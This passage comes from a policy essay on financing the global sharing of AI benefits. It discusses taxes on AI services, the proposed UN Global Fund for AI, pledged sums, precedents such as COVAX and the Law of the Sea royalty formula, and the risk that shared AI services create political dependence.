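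The proposed tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging business investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI bought from abroad would therefore pay no tax on it, though this kind of change makes governments need new revenue. Companies that run downloaded models on their own computers would also avoid the tax unless governments kept track of advanced chips.

It also matters who bears the cost of a tax. In Case C, suppose each person outside the rich nation spends $1,000 a year on its AI services, and their governments tax this at 10 percent, collecting $100 per person. If the companies raise prices enough to recover half, only $50 comes from abroad, and the country's own users pay the rest. By comparison, someone on $12,000 needs another $18,000 to reach the $30,000 floor.

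Powerful countries may also retaliate. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together and cite the European Union, which passed its AI Act despite American opposition. Most poor countries have far less bargaining power than Canada, so they probably can't act without a coalition.

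### What has been agreed and what has been paid

In September 2024 UN members asked the secretary-general how voluntary contributions could pay for AI capacity in developing countries. He answered in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). The proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. It would help a group of countries with almost no AI capacity move up one level on a five-level scale within two to four years. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of certain transactions. At the lower rate, raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions.

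At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 percent of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to the United Nations. In July, he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, The Eastleigh Voice reported in *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, marks the financing milestone "Completed" because he had submitted his report.

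The summit ended with the New Delhi Declaration, which called for AI to be shared fairly and not concentrated in a few hands. The National (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed it. Governments, companies and researchers then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Before the meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) had argued in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that almost nobody disagrees when a diplomat says AI must benefit humanity, and that the harder task is to build institutions that make it happen.

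The table separates sums by how firm they are.

| Programme | Date | Sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | Proposed 2025 | $1 billion to $3 billion | A target |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative for Africa | Launched February 2026 | $10 billion | Money the organisers hope to raise |
| Microsoft and G42 in Kenya | 2024 | $1 billion | A planned commercial investment |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | 2024 | $100 million | A pledge |
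| AI for African development, from Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others | 2023 | £80 million | A commitment |
| US Export-Import Bank finance for AI purchases | January 2020 to September 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Approved finance for buying American technology |

Only the smallest sum records approved transactions, and that money financed American exports, so recipients may have to repay it. The African initiative, run by the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme, is moving from launch to delivery, according to UNDP (2026). It will start with five countries, Whitehead (2026) reported in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*.

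China has created a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, but China was the first to approve the agreement and the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The United States is less interested in joint institutions. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

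In November a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which covers AI and climate change, recognise that all countries need finance, data and computing power. The pledge is voluntary and creates "no new obligations".

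### How earlier promises turned out

The closest precedent for a global fund that buys something scarce is COVAX, which international health organisations set up in 2020 to supply Covid-19 vaccines to every country. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million. Rich countries had ordered first, directly from manufacturers. India then stopped most vaccine exports for much of 2021, which cut off COVAX's main supplier. By the end of that year, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

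COVAX eventually delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and its organisers estimate that this prevented at least 2.7 million deaths. But it was late when doses were needed most. Donors also sent doses that were close to expiring, and in December 2021 alone poorer countries turned down more than 100 million, many of which they could not have used in time. A fund that buys computing power could face similar delays if it has to wait behind the largest companies. Donated chips may arrive when they are nearly obsolete, or in places without enough electricity to run them.

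The rules for the deep seabed show that countries can agree on a formula for sharing money long before there is any. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made minerals on the international seabed "the common heritage of mankind". The convention also covers oil and gas from the outer continental shelf, more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. A country that exploits them pays nothing for the first five years at a site, 1 percent of the value of production in the sixth, and one percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7 percent. A country whose site produced $1 billion a year for twenty years would owe $840 million, or 4.2 percent of the total.

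By the end of 2025 nobody had owed a payment under this formula, and commercial mining of the international seabed had not begun. The convention also originally required mining companies to share technology. The United States refused to sign, and it still has not joined even though a 1994 agreement dropped the requirement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law instead. A Windfall Clause also sets its rates decades ahead, and it could meet the same difficulty once there are profits to share.

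The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 and joined by more than 140 parties, covers genetic resources such as medicinal plants. A researcher must get the source country's consent and agree on how to share any benefits. But a company may not need the plant if it can download the genetic sequence from a public database. Countries tried to close this gap with the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Large companies that profit from such sequences should pay the fund 1 percent of profits or 0.1 percent of revenue, but payment is voluntary. Its first contribution, that November, was $1,000 from a British start-up. Wiaterek and Snoeij observe that countries that supply genetic resources usually don't get the benefits in return. AI developers who collect text and images from around the world are in much the same position as companies that download genetic sequences.

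The pandemic agreement, adopted by the World Health Assembly in May 2025, tries to solve COVAX's problem of waiting behind other buyers for vaccines. Participating manufacturers would give the World Health Organization rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make in a pandemic, at least half of it free. Manufacturers made around 11 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses in 2021, so a fifth would have been around 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year. But the Assembly left the detailed rules for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and countries could not sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex.

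An older scheme for influenza gives some hope. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the rules that followed in 2011, companies that use the World Health Organization's flu network together pay about $28 million a year, and vaccine makers sign contracts promising part of their future pandemic production. Companies pay because they need the samples. Poorer countries could try something similar with AI if they controlled minerals, data or markets that developers needed, but they would have to bargain before developers found substitutes.

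The UN's fund for AI already shows some of the same weaknesses. Contributions would be voluntary, and nearly two years after UN members asked for financing options, Guterres was still preparing recommendations. Donors can also reduce their support after a fund is set up. Pledges to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria fell from $15.7 billion in 2022 to $11.3 billion in November 2025.

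### Whether help deepens dependence

Some critics think sharing can do harm even when the benefits reach a country. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes countries that have to adopt systems designed for other places and trained on Western data, while Western companies dominate their markets and crowd out local competitors. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

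Dennis and colleagues explain how a government can use the AI it shares with other countries to threaten them. If a country builds its hospitals and tax office around a foreign AI system, the supplier's government could threaten to cut it off unless the country votes a certain way. A leading state could also restrict trade in technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction as a favour.

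Suppliers can already cut off customers in other countries. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the email and other services of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because of European sanctions. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

Suppose that in Case C, people outside the rich nation depend on its AI for a third of their $12,000 incomes. If the rich nation withdrew the service, they would lose $4,000 each. The rich nation would lose the $1,000 a year that each of them pays, which totals $9.5 trillion, or about 1 percent of its income. Outsiders would therefore have to give in to almost any demand that cost them less than $4,000 each.

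Defenders of sharing can reply that refusing the service would leave outsiders at $8,000 from the start. Most countries already depend on others for medicines and aircraft. Competition also limits what any one supplier can demand, and the United States and China are both looking for partners. Wiaterek and Snoeij answer that this rivalry forces countries to choose a side. They suggest that large markets such as India bargain for better terms, including local access to the resources needed to build AI.

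Contracts and design can also reduce the danger. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for T7, the think-tank group that advises the G7, recommends binding access rights, clauses that guarantee continued service, and infrastructure that several countries govern together. It also favours small models that need less computing power. A downloaded model gives more protection because the supplier cannot switch it off, but the supplier also cannot stop its misuse. Countries could accept that risk for a model that gives crop advice and reject it for one that could help design a virus.

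The best reply to the dependence objection is therefore to share some control as well as services, though this does not solve the problem of scale. If the owners and machines in Case A were all in one country of 500 million people, that country would have to send $285 trillion abroad every year to pay everyone else the $30,000 floor, about 1,300 times the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024.
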